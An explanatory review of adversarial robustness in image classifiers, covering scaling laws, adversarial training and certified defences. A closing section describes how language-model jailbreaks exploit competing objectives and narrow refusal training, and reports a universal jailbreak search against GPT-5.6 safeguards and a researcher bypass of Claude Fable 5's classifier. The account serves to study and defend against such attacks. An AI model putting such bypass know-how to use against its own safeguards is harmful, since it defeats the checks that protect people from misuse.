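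Measurements on real images partly support the idea that robustness and accuracy conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when training images were scarce, but reduced it when they were plentiful. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to one of its fitted formulas, the size of the change needed roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

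The main objection to the theorem is that its conclusion is built into the choice of task. No classifier could be both robust and more than 95% accurate on that task, because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier does exist. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier instead, while adversarial training finds the robust one. Whether the theorem applies to photographs depends on which task they resemble, and human vision suggests the second. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile features.

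The RobustBench results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at current levels. The best model in April 2026 beats the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues on both, so the earlier networks were far from any limit the data imposes. A trade-off may still apply to the last few points of accuracy.

### Too little training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that their adversarially trained network classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. On handwritten digits, the same method reached about 90% on new pictures, only slightly below its training accuracy.

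They then proved that such a gap can come from the data alone. In their model, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered points. To resist an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount ε, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with ε²√d, where √d is about 55 for 3,072 dimensions. A robust and accurate classifier does exist in this model, and a learning method can find it with enough data.

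Digits are easier because almost every pixel is black or white. In a second model with two-valued inputs, rounding each input to the nearer of the two values removes small changes, so extra data is no longer needed. Rounding also worked on real digits.

This explanation predicts that scaling will improve robustness, and it has held up better than most. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts, one for giving the right label and one for keeping the same label under attack. The second part does not depend on knowing the right label, so unlabelled pictures can reduce it, and adding them improved robustness on CIFAR-10. The strongest recent defences also train on pictures made by image generators, but they use larger networks too, so the extra data does not account for all of their improvement.

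*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports cases in which more training data lowers the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained model. It also cites a proof that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. Schmidt's theorem gives only the minimum amount of data needed, so having that much does not guarantee robustness on photographs.

### Too few parameters

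A function with n adjustable parameters can usually fit n data points, but its output may change sharply between them, which an attacker can exploit. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting n points in d dimensions smoothly takes about n times d parameters.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of movement in the input. If L is small, an attacker has to move a picture a long way to change the answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law for a family of functions with p parameters is

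L ≥ √(nd / p)

With p = n, the constant is at least √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. With p = nd, it can be as low as about 1.

The proof uses the fact that a smooth function on a high-dimensional space takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose the labels are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. For at least one of these two values, a function with a small L is near it on only a tiny share of the space, about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L². This bound is close to the best possible, because placing a smooth bump on each data point fits the data with about n(d + 1) parameters.

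CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 brightness values each, so the law requires about 150 million parameters. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so pictures vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. This smaller number is called the effective dimension. For handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement from 47 million parameters to between 1 and 10 million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million, so the law's estimate was roughly right.

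If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is smaller than its pixel count by the same ratio, the requirement falls to between 3 and 30 million parameters. If the effective dimension is about 20, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate for pictures within one class, the requirement falls to 1 million. WideResNet-28-10, a common design for CIFAR-10, has about 36 million parameters and no robust accuracy after ordinary training. A shortage of parameters therefore cannot fully explain its lack of robustness, unless the effective dimension is close to the number of pixels. The requirement also grows with the number of training pictures, n.

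For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion. They called these comparisons "highly speculative". Their law covers networks that fit the training data so closely that they also fit some of its random errors, so it may not apply to a network whose training stops early. It also measures distance differently from the usual per-pixel limit. Finally, it sets a minimum size but does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth. Later papers, including *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), extend the law to more kinds of data, and the 2026 paper also covers models with several outputs. Neither paper shows that a large network will be smooth.

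### Geometry that makes attacks unavoidable

On a sphere with thousands of dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to any region that covers half of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used this fact in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) to prove that some classification problems have adversarial examples whatever the classifier. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to that class. By their formula, all but about one in seven million points of the class are either misclassified or within a distance of 0.1 of a point that gets a different label.

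Pictures fit better in a cube, where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. There the share of points that are misclassified or open to attack is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here ε is the straight-line distance that the attacker may move a picture, and U measures how concentrated the class is. U is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. If U is 100, at least 97% of the class is misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a picture with another label. For comparison, opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart.

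This result is weaker in practice. The standard test limits the change to each pixel, and under that limit the formula guarantees much less. At 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U is 1, so it guarantees nothing. More importantly, photographs are extremely concentrated. A class that used only half of the brightness range of every pixel would already have a U of at least 2 to the power 3,072, and no realistic ε could make up for that. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) notes that the argument that attacks become certain in high dimensions requires U to stay bounded as the dimension grows.

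Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. An ordinary network became much easier to fool as the pictures grew, as the linear theory would suggest. But they proved that the limit on the best possible classifier's robustness does not get worse with size, because an attacker must also make a proportionally larger change. Adversarially trained networks matched this result. With the same training, a CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool than a classifier of enlarged digits with nearly the same number of inputs. The researchers concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their size. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data and on the attacker's limits.

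Another geometric argument links adversarial vulnerability to ordinary mistakes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset and proved that any classifier's error rate limits how far away its nearest mistakes can be. The networks they trained came close to this limit. This suggests that improving accuracy should improve robustness, but the comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers found that more accurate models tended to be less robust.

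Human performance is the strongest evidence that geometry does not make current error rates unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. If that is roughly right, geometry allows a classifier to be much more accurate than the current 74%.

### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues study the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, rather than the dimension of the pictures. They define a network's perceptual manifold for cats as all possible inputs that it classifies as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this manifold, they start from random noise and follow the gradient upwards until the network's confidence in "cat" reaches 90%. They repeat this up to a million times from different noise.

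They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary, in two ways:

- The participation ratio compares the amount of variation in each direction. With λ for the variance along a direction, it is (Σλ)² / Σλ². If the samples varied equally in five directions and not at all in the others, it would be 5.
- The two-nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distance to its closest neighbour with its distance to the next closest. In high dimensions, the two distances are almost equal. With too few samples the method underestimates, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

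Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a dimension of about 10 when measured by participation ratio and about 20 when estimated from neighbouring points. For the region of inputs that an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy assigns to one class, the same measures gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and at least 500. An ordinary ImageNet classifier's regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while real pictures had about 20. CLIP's regions were just as large, and a meaningless string of letters produced a region as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". If a network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

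The theory predicts that more robust networks have smaller regions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%, the regions' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. Random noise was also further from the smaller regions. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the neighbour estimate about 150, far above the values for real pictures.

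Most samples looked like noise to a person, including all those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dogs and horses looked like the animals, and these classes had unusually low participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

The correlation is clear, but adversarial training may shrink the regions as a side effect of making networks robust, and no experiment has yet reduced the dimension directly and checked whether robustness follows. The measurement also partly reflects the fragility it is meant to explain. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change turns noise into a "cat", the samples remain almost pure noise, and a million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are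 typically only 60 to 70% confident about the test pictures they get right, and this could explain some of the shrinkage. The theory also does not explain why training produces such large regions, or why the best defences fall so far short of human robustness.

### Where scaling should work

If adversarial examples exist because networks have too little training data or too few parameters, scaling up both should make networks more robust. Schmidt's theorem implies that robustness requires more images, and Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that it requires more parameters. These are minimum requirements, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find a robust network. The two results support scaling up adversarial training, and the rise in robust accuracy since 2018 fits that prediction.

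The linear theory and the theory of fragile features both imply that scaling up ordinary training should not make networks robust, which matches the results for standard classifiers and for CLIP. Under either theory, scaling could still help once the training goal changes. The 2026 dimension result is consistent with this, since the regions stayed enormous in CLIP but shrank in networks trained to resist attacks.

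If the trade-off theorem or the geometric limits apply to photographs, scaling of any kind should eventually stop improving robust accuracy. Nobody knows where that ceiling would be, but estimates of human performance suggest that it is not close to 74%. If the problem is instead a shortage of data or compute, robust accuracy should keep rising with more of them to about the human level, rather than leveling off well below it.

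## Adversarial training: what more compute and data buy

The top models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard all rely on adversarial training, which researchers have scaled up to 6,000 times as many images as the original training set.

### The training loop

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its label, f(x + δ; θ) is the network's output for the altered picture, and L is the loss. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer part by finding weights θ that keep the loss low despite that change. Ordinary training solves the outer part with δ fixed at zero.

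Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a neural network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues followed is typical:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures.
2. Attack each one in ten steps, moving brightness values by 2/255 at a time and staying within 8/255 of the original.
3. Compute the loss on the results, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
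4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, discard the altered pictures, and start again with a new batch.

The trainer has to repeat the attack for every batch because the weights keep changing, and a picture that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it.

Most recent models use a loss called TRADES, which has two terms. One measures the error on the unaltered picture, and the other measures how much the network's output changes when the attack alters the picture. A multiplier on the second term sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

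Each update therefore takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. If one forward pass through the network is one unit of compute, an ordinary update takes three units, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass. Each of the attack's ten steps takes two units, because its backward pass computes a gradient for the picture and not for the weights, and so takes only about one unit. The ten steps add up to 20 units, and processing the unaltered picture adds one more. The TRADES loss adds six, for two more forward passes and a double-sized backward pass, which brings the total to 27.

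### Generated pictures as extra data

Longer training on the same pictures soon stops helping. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a small network's robust accuracy on new pictures jumped at epoch 100 of adversarial training, when the trainers first cut the size of the weight updates, and then fell as training continued. This is called robust overfitting, and it fits the theory that robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones.

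Results on the RobustBench leaderboard fit it too. In 2020, one team trained the same network design with and without extra images from outside CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 65.87% with the extra images and 57.14% without them.

In 2021 researchers began to make the extra pictures with diffusion models, programs that learn to turn random noise into pictures like those in their training set. A diffusion model that has seen only CIFAR-10 adds no new photographs, but it can supply endless variations, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise individual examples. In a 2025 paper, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the mixture for one network. With only the original pictures, it classified 56.9% of attacked test pictures correctly. When nine in ten of its training pictures came from a diffusion model,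 it classified 73.8% correctly. With no original pictures at all it still managed 73.6%. (These figures come from a 40-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.)

The quality of the generated pictures seems to matter more than their number. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-28-10 models from 2021 that reached 60.73% with 1 million generated pictures and 63.38% with 100 million. A 2023 model with the same design reached 67.31% with only 20 million pictures from a better generator, although the training recipes also differed in other ways.

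The table gives some of the leading models on RobustBench since the network of Mądry and colleagues, all tested at 8/255.

| Year | Pictures beyond the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled pictures from elsewhere | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Pictures from elsewhere | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
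| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years and by 8 points in the next four, even though the later models used far more data.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked whether the problem was just a lack of scale. Language-model developers answer such questions with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs and used to predict the result of a large one. The team fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that account for the quality of generated images.

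They trained eight WideResNet networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from three kinds of generator, at seven levels of quality measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones and is 0 if they match perfectly. It ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65 across the seven levels. Each network saw nearly every picture only once, so the results show how much an additional new picture helps. The project took more than 200 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

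Their main formula for the loss on attacked test pictures is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the team fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but E remains however large both become. Better pictures lower both B and E. The team fitted the basic constants on one set of pictures and the effect of quality on three more. The formula also predicted results on two sets that the team had not used for fitting.

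Training took about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data, versus about 6 × N × D for a language model. Part of the difference comes from the attack, and part from these networks applying each weight at many positions in the picture. By this rule, training the largest of the eight networks on 100 million pictures takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

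The formula shows how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger network and more pictures. With high-quality pictures, the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a network and a training set that are each about three times as large. Earlier record-holding networks were too big for their training sets. A network of 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute as the previous record-holder of 267 million, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

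The team then used more compute. Its best model trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, 300 million of them distinct, and training took more than 10²¹ operations. The model reached the 73.71% in the table, 3 points above the record at the time.

Further scaling looks much less promising. Even with unlimited perfect pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which the team also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is around a billion times what the record model used, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that meaningful progress needs better training algorithms and network designs, not just more scale.

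The estimate of 10³⁰ is an extrapolation over about nine orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. The plateau also depends on the formula. The team tried three. Two include the term E, which allows for a floor, and the third is a plain power law, which has no floor. For one set of pictures, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the other two put the floor at about 0.55, which no amount of compute could get below. The team regards the three results as similar, and over the range it tested they are, but they differ on whether a plateau exists, which matters more to a forecaster.

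The exact number is less certain than the conclusion that each further gain takes more compute and data. All three formulas describe steadily shrinking gains, and the results so far fit this pattern, since the last 3 points took about six times as many different generated images as the previous model used.

### What has happened since 2024

Wu and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.76%, using a vision transformer, a design that divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to compare. This is their own figure. RobustBench did not list the model as of April 2026, and the paper compares it with an older record of 71.07%, not with 73.71%. The route to the result is informative, though:

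- A mid-sized transformer trained for 2,000 epochs scored 71.31%.
- A larger one with the same training scored 72.17%.
- Training the mid-sized one for 6,000 epochs gave 72.52%.
- Training the larger one for 10,000 epochs gave 74.97%.

If an epoch here means 50,000 images, as it does for Bartoldson and colleagues, the best run used 500 million images counting repeats, the same number as the 2024 record, although only 50 million of them were distinct. The change of design therefore seems to have added about 1 percentage point of robust accuracy and 2 points of clean accuracy.

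Another apparent gain came from MeanSparse, an operation added to the 73.71% model after training. It raised the model's score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack cut the score to 73.10%, slightly worse than the model without MeanSparse.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements from using the diffusion model in a second way. The classifier trains on the model's generated pictures and also learns to make its internal representations resemble the model's. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1 million to 50 million generated pictures, well short of the record's scale. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of a decade of provable defences, still gives the 74% of Bartoldson and colleagues as the state of the art on CIFAR-10, so the gain in two years is at most one percentage point.

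The robust models also remain worse at classifying unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with the best classifiers without adversarial training. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered pictures and the best ordinary model gets 99.50%, a gap of 5.85 points. The robust models therefore make about 13 times as many mistakes. The accuracy gap for the ten most robust models is 13 points on ImageNet and 21 points on CIFAR-100.

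Part of this gap comes from network design, because the best ordinary models use different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared all 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, where he could find one, the average gap fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points. Most of these matches were similar designs, not identical ones. Still, if a company that expects few attackers used a robust model, its ordinary users would notice the extra errors.

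### How people do on the same pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested people, to find out whether the predicted plateau at 90% was an artefact of their formula or a real limit. They used the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, sorted the attacked versions too.

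Participants' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and at least 21% lower for every participant. The team assumed that people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the model got right. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the plateau the formula predicts.

This is because the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. The team counted a picture as valid only if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because a horse, for example, now looked like something else. The benchmark would still count "horse" as the correct answer, even though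 most people who looked at the picture disagreed.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The gap between the model and people is about 17 points with or without those pictures.

The study has weaknesses beyond its size. The team's figures imply that people also got between 11% and 15% of the unaltered originals wrong, since many of these tiny pictures are hard to make out. Those errors account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points by which people fall short of 100%. Also, the attack targeted the network, not the people. GPT-4 would score 85.31% by the same calculation, far above the most robust classifier in the world, but that wouldn't show that it is more robust, because nobody had attacked it.

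### Studies of people fooled by altered images

Bartoldson and colleagues summarise other researchers' attempts to mislead people on purpose. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ordinary networks, then showed those pictures to people. The changes made people less accurate when they saw a picture only briefly and had to answer quickly, but small changes generally did not reduce accuracy when people had enough time.

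Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs could fool people too. The changes were more effective when they came from an attack on a network that had already had robustness training, and people could not always identify the right class even with extra time. Veerabadran and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) found that subtle adversarial changes influence both human and machine perception. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the primate visual system are also susceptible to adversarial attacks.

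These results show that human vision is not immune to adversarial attacks, but not that people are as fragile as undefended classifiers, because no study described here brought people's accuracy near 0%. They suggest that people and robust networks rely on some of the same patterns. An attack on an ordinary network mostly exploits patterns that people ignore, so people do not notice it, whereas an attack on a robust network has to change something closer to what people look at.

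*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied robust ImageNet classifiers, including 17 from RobustBench, and found that robust networks do not necessarily categorize images the way people do. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that a network with more human-like robustness is a better tool for making pictures that deceive people.

### What ordinary scaling gives

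Adversarial training is expensive, so it would be convenient if larger models became robust without it. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
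- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, like those in some online tests for telling people from bots
- added objects
- corruptions such as noise and blur
- artistic versions of the same objects

The attack success rate here is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly at first but wrongly after the attack changes them. On average, the rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. The formula for size gives a success rate of about 42% against a model with 25 million parameters and 21% against one with a billion.

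Large models usually have large training sets, so these two figures overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the data was associated with an improvement of only 0.46 points, and ten times the parameters with an improvement of 12.5. The choice of data mattered more than the amount. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against a version of DINOv2, a model that learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected pictures. Models trained on 155 times as much data came close to that rate but did not match it.

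Zimmerli and colleagues compared people with five models, using one of the masks at three strengths. Six people got at least 93% of the pictures right at every strength. At the greatest strength, even the best model misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

These gains are real, but they concern a different problem from the one RobustBench measures. The masks and colour changes were the same for every model, and nobody searched for the version of each picture that would fool a particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues say someone should test whether their trends hold for gradient attacks. The larger models cope better with unusual pictures, which is useful in a car or a hospital, but the study gives no reason to think they are much harder to fool on purpose.

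### Protection against one kind of change

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of change it trained on. The software guide for *RobustBench* illustrates this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary classifier got 74.4% of them right, while three classifiers adversarially trained against tiny changes got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an exception, though. According to the guide, adversarial training does help on average across the full set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur.

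Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they tuned an ordinary network on pictures, half of which had coloured geometric masks. The network then handled masks of new shapes, sizes and angles well, and came close to human accuracy on the mask used to compare it with people. It failed when the masks had new colours.

This matters for any claim that a system is robust, because a real attacker can choose a kind of change that the designer left out of training. The designer can add each new kind, but the list of possible changes is endless, and training takes more compute with every addition.

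### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer for a given picture. No future attack can break the proof, so certified results hold up when re-tested, unlike the results of many other defences. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which its answer can be proved stable within the limit.

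One approach is to design the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. Suppose no score can change by more than 1 when the picture moves by a distance of 1, and "cat" leads the next class by 0.6. An attacker then has to move the picture by at least 0.3 to close the gap, because over that distance the score for "cat" can fall by at most 0.3 and the next class's score can rise by at most 0.3. Calculating this minimum distance takes a single pass through the network. However, the constraint stops the network from fitting the data as closely as it otherwise could.

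Another approach, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier. RobustBench keeps networks with random components off its leaderboard, because the randomness often does nothing except obstruct gradient attacks. But its guide makes an exception in principle for defences with a proof, and cites a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues on this method. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
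2. Let the classifier label every copy, and answer with the most common label.
3. Work out the share p of copies that get this label. If p is above one half, no change smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so it is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The proof works because a small shift of the picture changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. The formula gives the largest shift for which the winning label is guaranteed to keep its majority. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.64.

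This is the straight-line distance between pictures, whereas the standard benchmark limits how much each value can change. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the picture by 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers changing every value by only about 3/255. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, at least 99.975% of the noisy copies would have to get the same label.

The main drawback is that the noise makes the classifier less accurate. A σ of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, and a 32-by-32 picture with that much noise is hard for anyone to recognise. Less noise gives better accuracy but a smaller radius. The method is also slow, because the defender can only estimate p from a sample. To certify 8 steps in the example above with 99.9% confidence, the network would have to give the same label to about 27,000 noisy copies of one picture.

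More data helps certified models too. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated pictures have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points for networks with limits on how quickly their scores change. It also cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, where each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. If this rate continues, further gains will need far more data, since ten doublings mean about a thousand times as many pictures. The review expresses doubt that anyone can scale data this way indefinitely.

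A certificate also covers only the changes it describes. Heavy fog changes most of a picture's brightness values by far more than 3 steps, so the proof does not apply, and a network with a certificate for every test picture could still fail in bad weather.

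## Jailbreaks of language models and the safeguards against them

A certified defence needs a precise limit on what an attacker may change, and there is no agreed limit for text. Developers of language models therefore rely on safeguards without formal guarantees. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, add filters and monitors, and fix weaknesses as people report them.

Most of this effort goes into stopping universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Serious misuse usually takes many answers, so a jailbreak that extracts only one is of limited use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-5.6 models in July, estimates that a model must complete dozens to hundreds of steps to help an attacker meaningfully with hacking. If each step needed its own jailbreak, the effort required would grow quickly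 and the quality of the help would fall.

### Why refusal training leaves openings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including some that is dangerous. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, give helpful answers and refuse certain requests. This second stage teaches the model when to withhold the dangerous knowledge but does not remove it.

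*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gave an influential account of why safety training fails. It argued that a model is trained towards competing goals, to be helpful and to refuse, and that an attacker can word a request so that refusing goes against the model's other training. It also argued that refusal generalises less widely than ability. A model learns many languages, formats and styles in its first stage of training, but the refusal examples cover far fewer, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without treating it as one to refuse. The paper concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, and that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

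Stricter refusals also turn away more legitimate users, and OpenAI's tests on biology prompts show this tradeoff. GPT-5.4 gave a safe reply to 96.1% of prompts about severe misuse but refused 30.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1.1% of the harmless prompts but gave a safe reply to slightly fewer of the severe ones, 94.3%.

### The layers of a 2026 system

Refusal training is the innermost layer. The next layer is a set of classifiers, smaller programs that check users' requests and the model's replies. In the GPT-5.6 models, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, assesses what kind of risk a reply poses and blocks the reply if the risk is high. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6%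 of the high-risk cybersecurity material.

A text filter can miss harmful content in an unfamiliar form, the same weakness that Wei and his co-authors described in refusal training. Some developers therefore also monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers that its units produce as it runs. When these activations suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the reply while a separate check runs, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train new monitors for each model because activation patterns differ between models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends these monitors because they respond to what the model is computing as well as to what it writes, which often makes them harder to bypass than text filters.

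The next layer of safeguards covers the whole account. Someone searching for a jailbreak usually makes many failed attempts, which leave a record. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds, and can limit what they may ask or ban them. It also gives vetted researchers looser restrictions so that it can set stricter rules for everyone else. An attacker on an image benchmark faces no such review and can try as many altered pictures as the computing budget allows.

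Developers also patch holes after they or outsiders find them. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 safeguards. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
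| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so nearly all of the protection came from blocking. The 0% figure applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had studied before fixing the system.

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if they failed independently. But an attacker looks for inputs that get past every layer at once, and the 2017 study of combined image defences found that the combinations were little stronger than their parts. OpenAI tries to make the layers' mistakes less alike by training its biology refusals separately from its classifiers. A company that runs the model on its own computers also has two advantages that the image defences lacked, because ordinary attackers cannot see the weights or the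 classifiers' scores and the company can change the system during an attack.

### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic protects its Claude Fable 5 model in a similar way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a spectrum of cybersecurity requests from clearly harmless, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. A classifier blocks everything beyond a point that Anthropic deliberately sets among the requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the extra blocked region a safety margin.

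The margin makes jailbreaks less useful because many of them move the boundary only a little, so an attacker who succeeds may get an answer that was harmless anyway. Unlike a certified defence, the margin comes with no proof that an attacker cannot get past it.

Days after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to a temporary suspension of the model. Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the same results and concluded that the bypass had reached only into the margin. Anthropic was judging its own product, but anyone with access to the weaker models could in principle check that judgement. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more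 harmless requests during ordinary programming.

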